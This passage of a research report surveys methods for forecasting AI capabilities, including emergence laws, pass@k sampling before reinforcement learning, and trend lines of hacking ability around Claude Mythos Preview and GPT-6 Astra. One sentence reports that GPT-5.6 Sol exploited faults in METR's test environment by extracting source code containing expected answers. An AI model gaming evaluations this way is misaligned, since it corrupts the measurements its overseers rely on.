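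The study used these four benchmarks because larger OpenLLaMA models were already known to beat chance on them, so it has no negative cases from which to estimate a false-alarm rate. The formula produces an elbow for any task, even one that no model of this kind would ever learn.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the weak model already has or teaches it a new one, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. On MMLU, putting more examples in the prompt did not move the elbow, but a very restricted form of fine-tuning moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. This suggests the weights have to change, though perhaps not by much.

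Later work indicates that small changes are often enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the measured performance gap. *Bits That Count* tries to distinguish unlocking an existing ability from teaching a new one by measuring how much generalisable information a model learns. A few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability already exists, while teaching a new ability produces a different pattern. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines this measure.

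What a forecast means depends on whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the weak model already has or teaches it a new one. If fine-tuning only reveals the ability, anyone who can fine-tune the weak model can already use it, so a safety plan timed to the forecast date would come too late. If fine-tuning teaches the ability, the extrapolation assumes that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples produces the same ability as a larger pretraining run (the initial training on general text). Results on the four benchmarks give some support for this assumption but don't prove that it holds elsewhere.

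Developers can also shift the point where scores start to rise by training a model on material that resembles the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that sudden jumps largely disappear after adjusting for this practice, including jumps that the choice of score cannot explain. After the adjustment, accuracy on MMLU starts to rise in much smaller models. If a developer adds such material to the next model's training, the ability will probably appear earlier than an emergence law fitted to the current model predicts.

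### Post-training and hints

The law covers only pretraining. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, can then add abilities without changing the pretraining loss. Coding agents are an extreme case, because a model with only pretraining usually can't operate the tools it needs to complete a task.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, looked for signs of coding ability before post-training. They took successful attempts by frontier agents to repair software and reran the tests after each code change to find the first step at which the tests passed. They then gave pretrained models everything before that step and measured the probability each model assigned to the successful action.

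Across ten models, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The correlation was 0.988 when Yu and colleagues let each model write 16 continuations from the same point and counted a success if any passed the tests. The pretrained models' scores on HumanEval, the benchmark in OpenAI's forecast, had a correlation of −0.394 with the same SWE-bench scores.

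These measurements rank models but do not predict when an ability will appear. They also need a stronger agent that has already solved the task. The hints used by van Adrichem and colleagues have a similar requirement, but they do predict when an ability will appear, and much further ahead than fine-tuning can. On GSM8K, their best forecast spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, compared with 3.9-fold for the emergence law, but it depended on help from a second model. When they only put part of the solution in the prompt, one version predicted scores that were far too low and another far too high once the target model had more than ten times the compute.

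### Observational scaling laws

A forecaster who can't train models can use ones that others have released. Developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute, so a single curve of score against compute fits these models badly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure of general ability. They collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first number, roughly an average of the scores, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

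To predict another task, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *h* × σ(β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α),

where *S*₁ to *S*₃ are the model's three numbers, σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *h* is the maximum score, and the remaining constants come from the fit. For tasks such as unscrambling words, which Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict 30 stronger ones. It was much more accurate than a curve based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up. In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models.

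The method is limited as an early warning because its input is a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which aren't available until the model exists. Forecasting a future model's performance therefore requires forecasting those scores first. The fit also needs some models that already score slightly above chance, whereas the emergence law was designed for cases where none does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also puts models on a common scale, and uses it to track capabilities over a longer period and project them forward.

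*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tested whether such relationships last. For each of six benchmarks, it used thousands of post-trained models to estimate the score that 98% of models stay below at a given level of pretraining compute. It then checked these estimates against models from the following months, at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below the estimates stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, the score that 98% of models stayed below kept rising. A forecast based on pretraining compute and older models would therefore have predicted strong mathematical performance later than it arrived.

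## Reasoning gained through reinforcement learning: signs in the model beforehand

Much of a model's improvement in mathematics and programming after pretraining comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model samples a group of attempts, often 16. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each program against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

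The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), weights each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

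This can make progress look flat and then abrupt. A group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, where *p* is the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of groups of attempts give the model nothing to learn from. But each success the model learns from can raise the pass rate, which makes the next success more likely, so learning speeds up. A test with one attempt per problem shows almost none of this improvement until the pass rate reaches a few percent.

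### Sampling many times before training

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. PassUntil used repeated sampling to forecast the results of pretraining. If reinforcement learning mainly makes occasional successes reliable, sampling the model repeatedly before that training might also show which problems it will later solve in one attempt.

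A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average pass@*k* of its problems, and it can distinguish models that have the same ordinary score. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time and one that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest both score 10% at *k* = 1. At *k* = 100, the first scores almost 100% and the second still scores 10%.

Some evidence suggests that the abilities a model shows after reinforcement learning are present beforehand. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after such training. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 71.1% to 84.4%, but the two versions preferred a different next token at only about 4% of positions.

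### What the base model could already solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics tests mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

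In a controlled run, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
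| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. Sampling the base model enough times would therefore have revealed in advance nearly every problem the model could solve after training.

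However, pass@256 was far too high as a forecast of accuracy. It was 69.1% on the new problems before training, and single-attempt accuracy after training was 28.3%. The gap stayed above 40 points with all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@*k* in mathematics, where the grader checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the model solved, at least one line of reasoning was correct.

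Factual recall shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning answered factual questions much better than their base models when allowed up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised pass@*k* well above the base model's at every *k*. Sampling the base model would therefore not have revealed those gains.

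### Replies and a statistical retest

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two early objections to Yue and colleagues. One is that a correct answer should count only if the reasoning is valid. The other, from the developers of ProRL, is that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve.

Yang's own objection is that separate error bars at each *k* cannot establish that two curves cross, because estimates such as pass@100 and pass@101 come from nearly the same samples. Yang retested four of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues had used. Three of the crossings had no statistical support, and the fourth passed narrowly but failed after a correction for multiple tests.

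The length limit on answers also matters, because the checker counts an unfinished answer as wrong. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the curves did cross on the same 1,000 problems.

Yang then gave four trained models 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them from ProRL, began to fall behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts per problem. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues described therefore occurs in some models but not all.

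The base model's pass@*k* is also not always an upper limit on pass@*k* after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school mathematics. Checkpoints with a higher pass@*k* beforehand generally had a higher pass@*k* afterwards, so the measure still helped predict which would do well.

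### Predicting which problems will improve

Predictions for individual problems are much weaker. Yang gives an example of two AIME problems, each of which the base model solved 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

The ProRL model never solved 12 of the 27 problems that the base model had solved exactly once, but on the other 15 its success rate rose to a median of seven times the base model's. Overall, it failed on 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once and solved about 11 that the base model never had. On most of the newly failed problems that Yang examined, the ProRL model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

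*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measured how predictable such gains were in 18 reinforcement learning and related runs from two base models with 1.5 billion parameters. It focused on competition problems that the base model solved in fewer than about 10% of attempts. Different runs from the same base model improved on largely the same problems, so the gains were not random.

The base model's pass rate nevertheless predicted the gains poorly. The correlations were only 0.19 and 0.29, or about 4% and 10% of the variation that a perfect predictor could explain. The best available signal, how often a larger model from the same family solved the problem, explained 30% and 24% of that variation. Combining all the signals did no better.

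Final accuracy was easier to predict than improvement, since problems that start with a higher pass rate tend to end with one. Predicting improvement matters more for a warning, because high final accuracy may reflect an ability the model already had before training.

Results from an existing trained model predicted a new run's gains better than any signal from before training. A developer with a new base model won't have such results, but could do a short trial run. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) proposes this, and uses evaluations before and after the short run to estimate how well each task will respond to training.

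Occasional successes can also be false alarms. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time, excluding those never solved during training. Of the problems they could classify consistently across three runs, between 41% and 54% still had a pass rate below 10% at the end of training.

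The gap remained when the researchers made sure that every group contained one correct attempt, and when they raised the group size to 64 in another test. The reasoning behind the correct answers was often incoherent or wrong, so a success did not necessarily give the model a method it could reuse. These successes came during training, so the percentages are not exact false-alarm rates for sampling before training. They do show that one correct answer is weak evidence that an ability is coming.

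Ordinary test scores can also be misleading for whole models. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), repeating supervised fine-tuning kept raising a model's score but reduced how much it gained from the reinforcement learning that followed. Loss on held-out examples better predicted the model's performance after reinforcement learning.

### A plateau that begins at zero

The hardest case for pass@*k* is a task on which the base model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the DELTA benchmark to study such tasks. Its main task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining.

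In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts every tape containing a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures are still consistent with an average pass rate of up to about 0.02%, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, also made no progress.

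Sun and colleagues then split the training into two stages:

1. They gave partial credit, equal to the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test.
2. They continued from that checkpoint but rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

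Each training step included 768 attempts, 16 on each of 48 puzzles, so a pass rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in most steps. Partial credit seems to have improved the model enough for such successes to occur. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, but unlike the networks that learned modular addition, this model had not already mastered its training examples.

Reusing earlier successful answers made accuracy start rising sooner, but it then climbed more slowly. Showing the model which test cases it had failed made the rise start even sooner but made training less stable. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were related to the target. Puzzles about matching colour patterns worked, but equally difficult ones that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

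Sampling the original model gave no sign of this gain. Partial credit improved before the rise, but it also improved a little on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a correct program. Treating rising partial credit as a warning would therefore have correctly predicted the gain on the easier puzzles but falsely predicted one on the harder puzzles, without indicating when to expect either.

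*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests more broadly what zero successes mean. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. They then had to carry out sequences of two to four operations. Qu prepared six versions of each model with different earlier training, sampled each version 64 times on 150 new problems, and gave all 18 the same reinforcement learning.

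| Successes in 64 samples before training | Versions | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one problem solved | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| No problem solved | 9 | 1 | 8 |

So the sign was right for 17 of the 18 versions. Among the nine that had some success, ranking by pass@64 beforehand almost matched ranking by final accuracy. Testing the two operations separately was less informative. One version of each of the three models performed both operations perfectly but solved no sequences, and only one of these three versions later improved.

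That version of Google's Gemma was also the only one for which the forecast was wrong. Its accuracy rose from zero to an average of 47.6%. Qu later found that before training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A forecaster who had sampled the training problems as well as the test problems would have seen this early sign.

More attempts can also uncover successes that a smaller test misses. Yang points out that pass rates of 0.1% and 0.001% will usually both produce no success in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the 0.1% rate and only 4% at the 0.001% rate. The significance of a zero therefore depends on how many attempts training will make.

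### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Once a reinforcement learning run is under way, its own progress can be used for forecasting. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*).

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, and *A* is its ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and *B* controls how steep the rise is.

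The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the irregular first 1,500, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. Across three shorter runs with identical settings, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points, so the error was within normal variation. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%.

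The forecast is less impressive as a warning, because most of the improvement had already happened. With the fitted values, *C*_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours and *B* = 1.70, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half would take 26 days on the 80 GPUs the team describes using for a run, but would add only about 5% of the total gain.

The method also requires stable training. Several widely used recipes became unstable before they reached the scale of the longest run. When 10–15% of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of cut-off answers, which is a leading indicator of a failing run rather than of a new ability.

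*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line plotted against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Developers can increase compute by much more than that. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

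Neither curve is useful for prediction until the pass rate has started to rise. During the 450 nearly flat training steps on the Manufactoria puzzles, curves with ceilings of 1% and 100% would have fitted the data about equally well.

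## The 2026 jump in hacking ability: what trend lines had predicted

Outsiders can't follow a model's pass rate during training, so they forecast by extending trend lines through finished releases. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was a hard test of this method. Anthropic considered the model so capable at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. Several groups were already publishing trends in hacking ability before the announcement.

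### How a time horizon is computed

Most of these trends use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. The model itself may be much faster or slower. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

1. Measure how long people take to complete each task in a large set.
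2. Have the model attempt each task about eight times.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = σ(*a* − *b* × log₂ *t*),

where *t* is the human time in minutes, σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. The chance is one half when log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). With *a* = 4.14 and *b* = 0.6, that is about two hours. The same curve crosses 80% at only 24 minutes, so horizons at different levels of reliability are not comparable.

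To get a trend, researchers fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. Its doubling time *d* gives the forecast:

horizon after *m* months = horizon now × 2^(*m*/*d*).

### The trends before April 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, applies this method to its own hacking tasks. It requires 80% reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months, which it published only after Mythos Preview had outperformed the trend it implied.

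Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that models' time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours.

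| Trend | Skill | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| METR data without Mythos, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

AISI worked out the last row from METR's results after April, but it uses only earlier models.

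AISI's estimate of a year's growth doubled in three months. Its check on the February figure didn't indicate that a revision of this size was possible. With any single model left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that excludes both the 8 months AISI had estimated in November and the faster progress that followed. Such a check measures only how much the fit depends on individual models, so it can't show whether the next model will follow the same curve.

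Company safety reports contained little data to extrapolate from. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gave a score of 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test in which a model has to complete a whole attack. Mythos Preview later scored 29.2%. No one can extrapolate a trend from a score of zero, a problem that hints and repeated sampling were meant to solve.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) made a more specific forecast, but only on the day of the announcement. It predicted a METR time horizon of 16 hours, compared with about 12 for Opus 4.6. It estimated this from the benchmark scores Anthropic had just published for the finished model, using the relationship between such scores and time horizons in earlier models.

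### Off the end of the scale

Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's suite, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested soon afterwards, did the same on five of the six.

The February trend implied a horizon far shorter than eight hours by April. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to about 40 minutes by April. AISI's fitted curve may have been above Sonnet 4.5, but it would have had to be about twelve times higher than this estimate to reach eight hours.

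AISI could not determine from these tasks how far above the trend the two models were, because the longest task takes 12 hours and the models hardly ever failed. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI also could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Only later releases could settle that, so a forecaster who waits for confirmation would recognize a faster trend months late.

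A different problem came up in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited faults in the test environment, for instance by extracting source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

### How Epoch AI arrived at seven months

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the most careful estimate of the size of the jump. Epoch AI collected results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and combined them into one index, using a modified version of its general capabilities index. In the general index, each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness:

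expected score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty)).

Fitting all of these together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI then plotted the abilities against release dates and drew a straight line through the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was far above it. Dividing the vertical gap by the slope turns it into time:

months ahead = (model's ability − trend at its release) / trend's rise per month.

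If the trend rose by 2 points a month, for example, a model 14 points above it would be seven months ahead. At 1.5 points a month, it would be more than nine months ahead, and at 2.5 points, less than six.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would therefore have reached this level in about November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

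Nobody could have drawn this graph in April, because scores on many of the benchmarks used for the first comparisons were already close to the maximum, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equal on them. The gap became visible once developers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the seven-month figure was measured in retrospect.

The result also rests on some judgement calls. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, and a model passes if it can use the flaw to run code of its own choosing. Many of the flaws probably can't be used this way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It reports that any ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results. Some benchmarks count only the first attempt, while others allow as many as 16. Much of the jump comes from four of the benchmarks.

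Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview came from people confusing two versions of the model. Testers first received an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

Whether the model broke a trend also depends on whether the trend is plotted against time or compute. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that it did not, given the time that had passed and its larger size, but that the renewed ability to increase size was effectively a trend break itself. A model can lie on the curve for its compute and still arrive months early because its developer increased compute by more than usual. Anthropic knew the size of that increase in advance, while people who had only release dates to go by did not.

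### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The estimate of seven months applies mainly to exploiting known software flaws. Attackers also have to find flaws, and it is unclear how much AI has advanced at that.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. One security startup reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

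Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the gain was probably in raising fewer false positives and judging severity better.

Forecasters had no trend line to extend, because models had already saturated every public benchmark that measured the ability to find flaws in source code. A count of reported flaws is a poor substitute for a benchmark, since it rises with effort as well as ability.

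### Steps completed on a simulated network

AISI's simulated networks come closer to measuring progress, because a model can complete part of an attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

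A score that counted only complete attacks would have stayed at zero until April, although Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. How much warning did that give? Suppose a model succeeds at each step with the same probability *q* and stops at its first failure. Then

average steps = *q* + *q*² + … + *q*³², and chance of finishing = *q*³².

Solving the first equation for *q* gives the chance of finishing that each average implies:

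| Model | Average steps | Success per step | Implied chance of finishing | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the chance of finishing. By this calculation, a model that averages 16 steps should already finish about one attempt in five, so the first complete attack must have been close. Both models finished less often than the calculation implies. With ten attempts each, that could be chance, but it could also be because a few steps are much harder than the rest. If so, the average number of steps overstates how close a model is to finishing.

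The step count was therefore a leading indicator, but it led by only about two months, the time between Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and its announcement of Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, also identifies Opus 4.6 as a notable jump.

It is harder to tell whether the count had risen smoothly before that. AISI tested seven other models on the same network, but the two oldest had only a tenth of the token budget, and four others made only five attempts each at the full budget. Models get further with more tokens, and attempts by the same model vary, so these results show the earlier trend only roughly. The rise from 16 to 22 steps is much less abrupt than the rise from no complete attacks to three in ten.

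A graph with one point per model name can also hide part of the change, because it gives every checkpoint of a model the same release date. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower.

### From no successes to all of them

In April, AISI wrote that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin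 (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had not seen this coming. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

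The test was easier than attacking a real network. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no person or AI system was responding to the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These caveats limit what the result implies for real companies, but they do much less to explain why one model always failed and its successors always succeeded.

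Tests of single skills gave only a faint sign of such a contrast. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Going from 85% to 100% makes a much larger difference in a long attack than it does to a test score. If an attack required 20 consecutive tasks, each as hard as those in the second row, a model with an 85% success rate would complete it 4% of the time. Forecasters should therefore pay attention to the remaining failures on a nearly saturated test, even though the score can hardly rise further. Irregular's results could also have misled forecasters, since it observed no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

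The clearest advance warning came from the developer. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, given strong preliminary test results, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" hacking ability, one level above the rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. This gave outsiders about three months' notice before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the warning came from testing a model that OpenAI had already built, so it did not require a forecast.

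### Mathematics

Forecasts also underestimated progress in mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4. About two years after Tao's estimate, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, which had by then also helped solve long-standing open problems. The estimates from older models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* had also underestimated progress.

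A better trend line would not have predicted when AI systems would solve the open problems. A time horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, and no such figure exists for a problem that nobody has solved. Benchmarks are also limited, because their problems have known answers and their scores stop at 100%. Neither measure covers the range of difficulty between a saturated benchmark and a famous conjecture, and a forecaster has to guess how wide that range is.

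### Was the warning good enough?

Those who think so can point out that every trend in hacking ability showed rapid growth. Even the slowest, at 9.8 months per doubling, implied that the length of tasks models could complete would more than double within a year. An organisation that took Epoch AI's line seriously would have expected a model like Mythos Preview before the end of 2026, and could have started to prepare in 2025. At the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, Mythos Preview was only three months ahead of the line, about as far ahead as GPT-5.5 was. In software, AISI found that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, although a single new model can't change a fitted trend much.

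But seven months is a large error compared with the warning times that other methods offer. Fine-tuning weak models gave Snell and colleagues the equivalent of about 5 to 11 months of warning at recent growth rates, so an error of seven months could use up most or all of that. An organisation that had planned to finish its repairs by November would have been more than half a year late. AISI's faster estimate would have been more useful, but it was not public. None of the trends specified what a model would be able to do at a given level, so security teams could not use them to predict when the abilities they have to plan for would arrive, such as taking over a company network without help.

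Most of the forecasts described here also erred in the same direction, predicting progress later than it came. AISI shortened its doubling time and then saw two models exceed the new trend, Zero Energy fell sooner than its builders expected, and mathematics advanced faster than forecast. But these cases attracted attention because they were surprising, just as Boettiger and Hastings selected animal populations because they had collapsed. Models that land on or below the trend get fewer articles. The errors may therefore be less consistent than they look, and moving every predicted date earlier may not correct them. To measure how often trend lines are wrong, someone would have to fit a line for each leading model since early 2025, using only the models released before it, and record every error, including when progress came later than predicted.

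## Whether a warning would leave time for alignment work

Trend lines across models can be wrong by months. Alarms that read a network's internals during training work on a much shorter timescale.

### From training steps to days

In Howe's experiments, the alarm for copying went off at a median of 84.3% of the steps to the ability. Suppose this rule held for a 90-day training run that proceeds at a steady speed. If the transition comes on day *T*, then

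lead time = (1 − 0.843) × *T* ≈ 0.16 × *T*.

A transition on day 60 would give about nine days of warning. Howe's individual runs ranged from 74% to 90%, so the lead could also be as short as 6 days or as long as 16:

| Transition | Alarm | Lead time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 15 (0.7% of the run) | Hour 13 | 2.4 hours | 1.5–3.9 hours |
| Day 10 | Day 8.4 | 1.6 days | 1.0–2.6 days |
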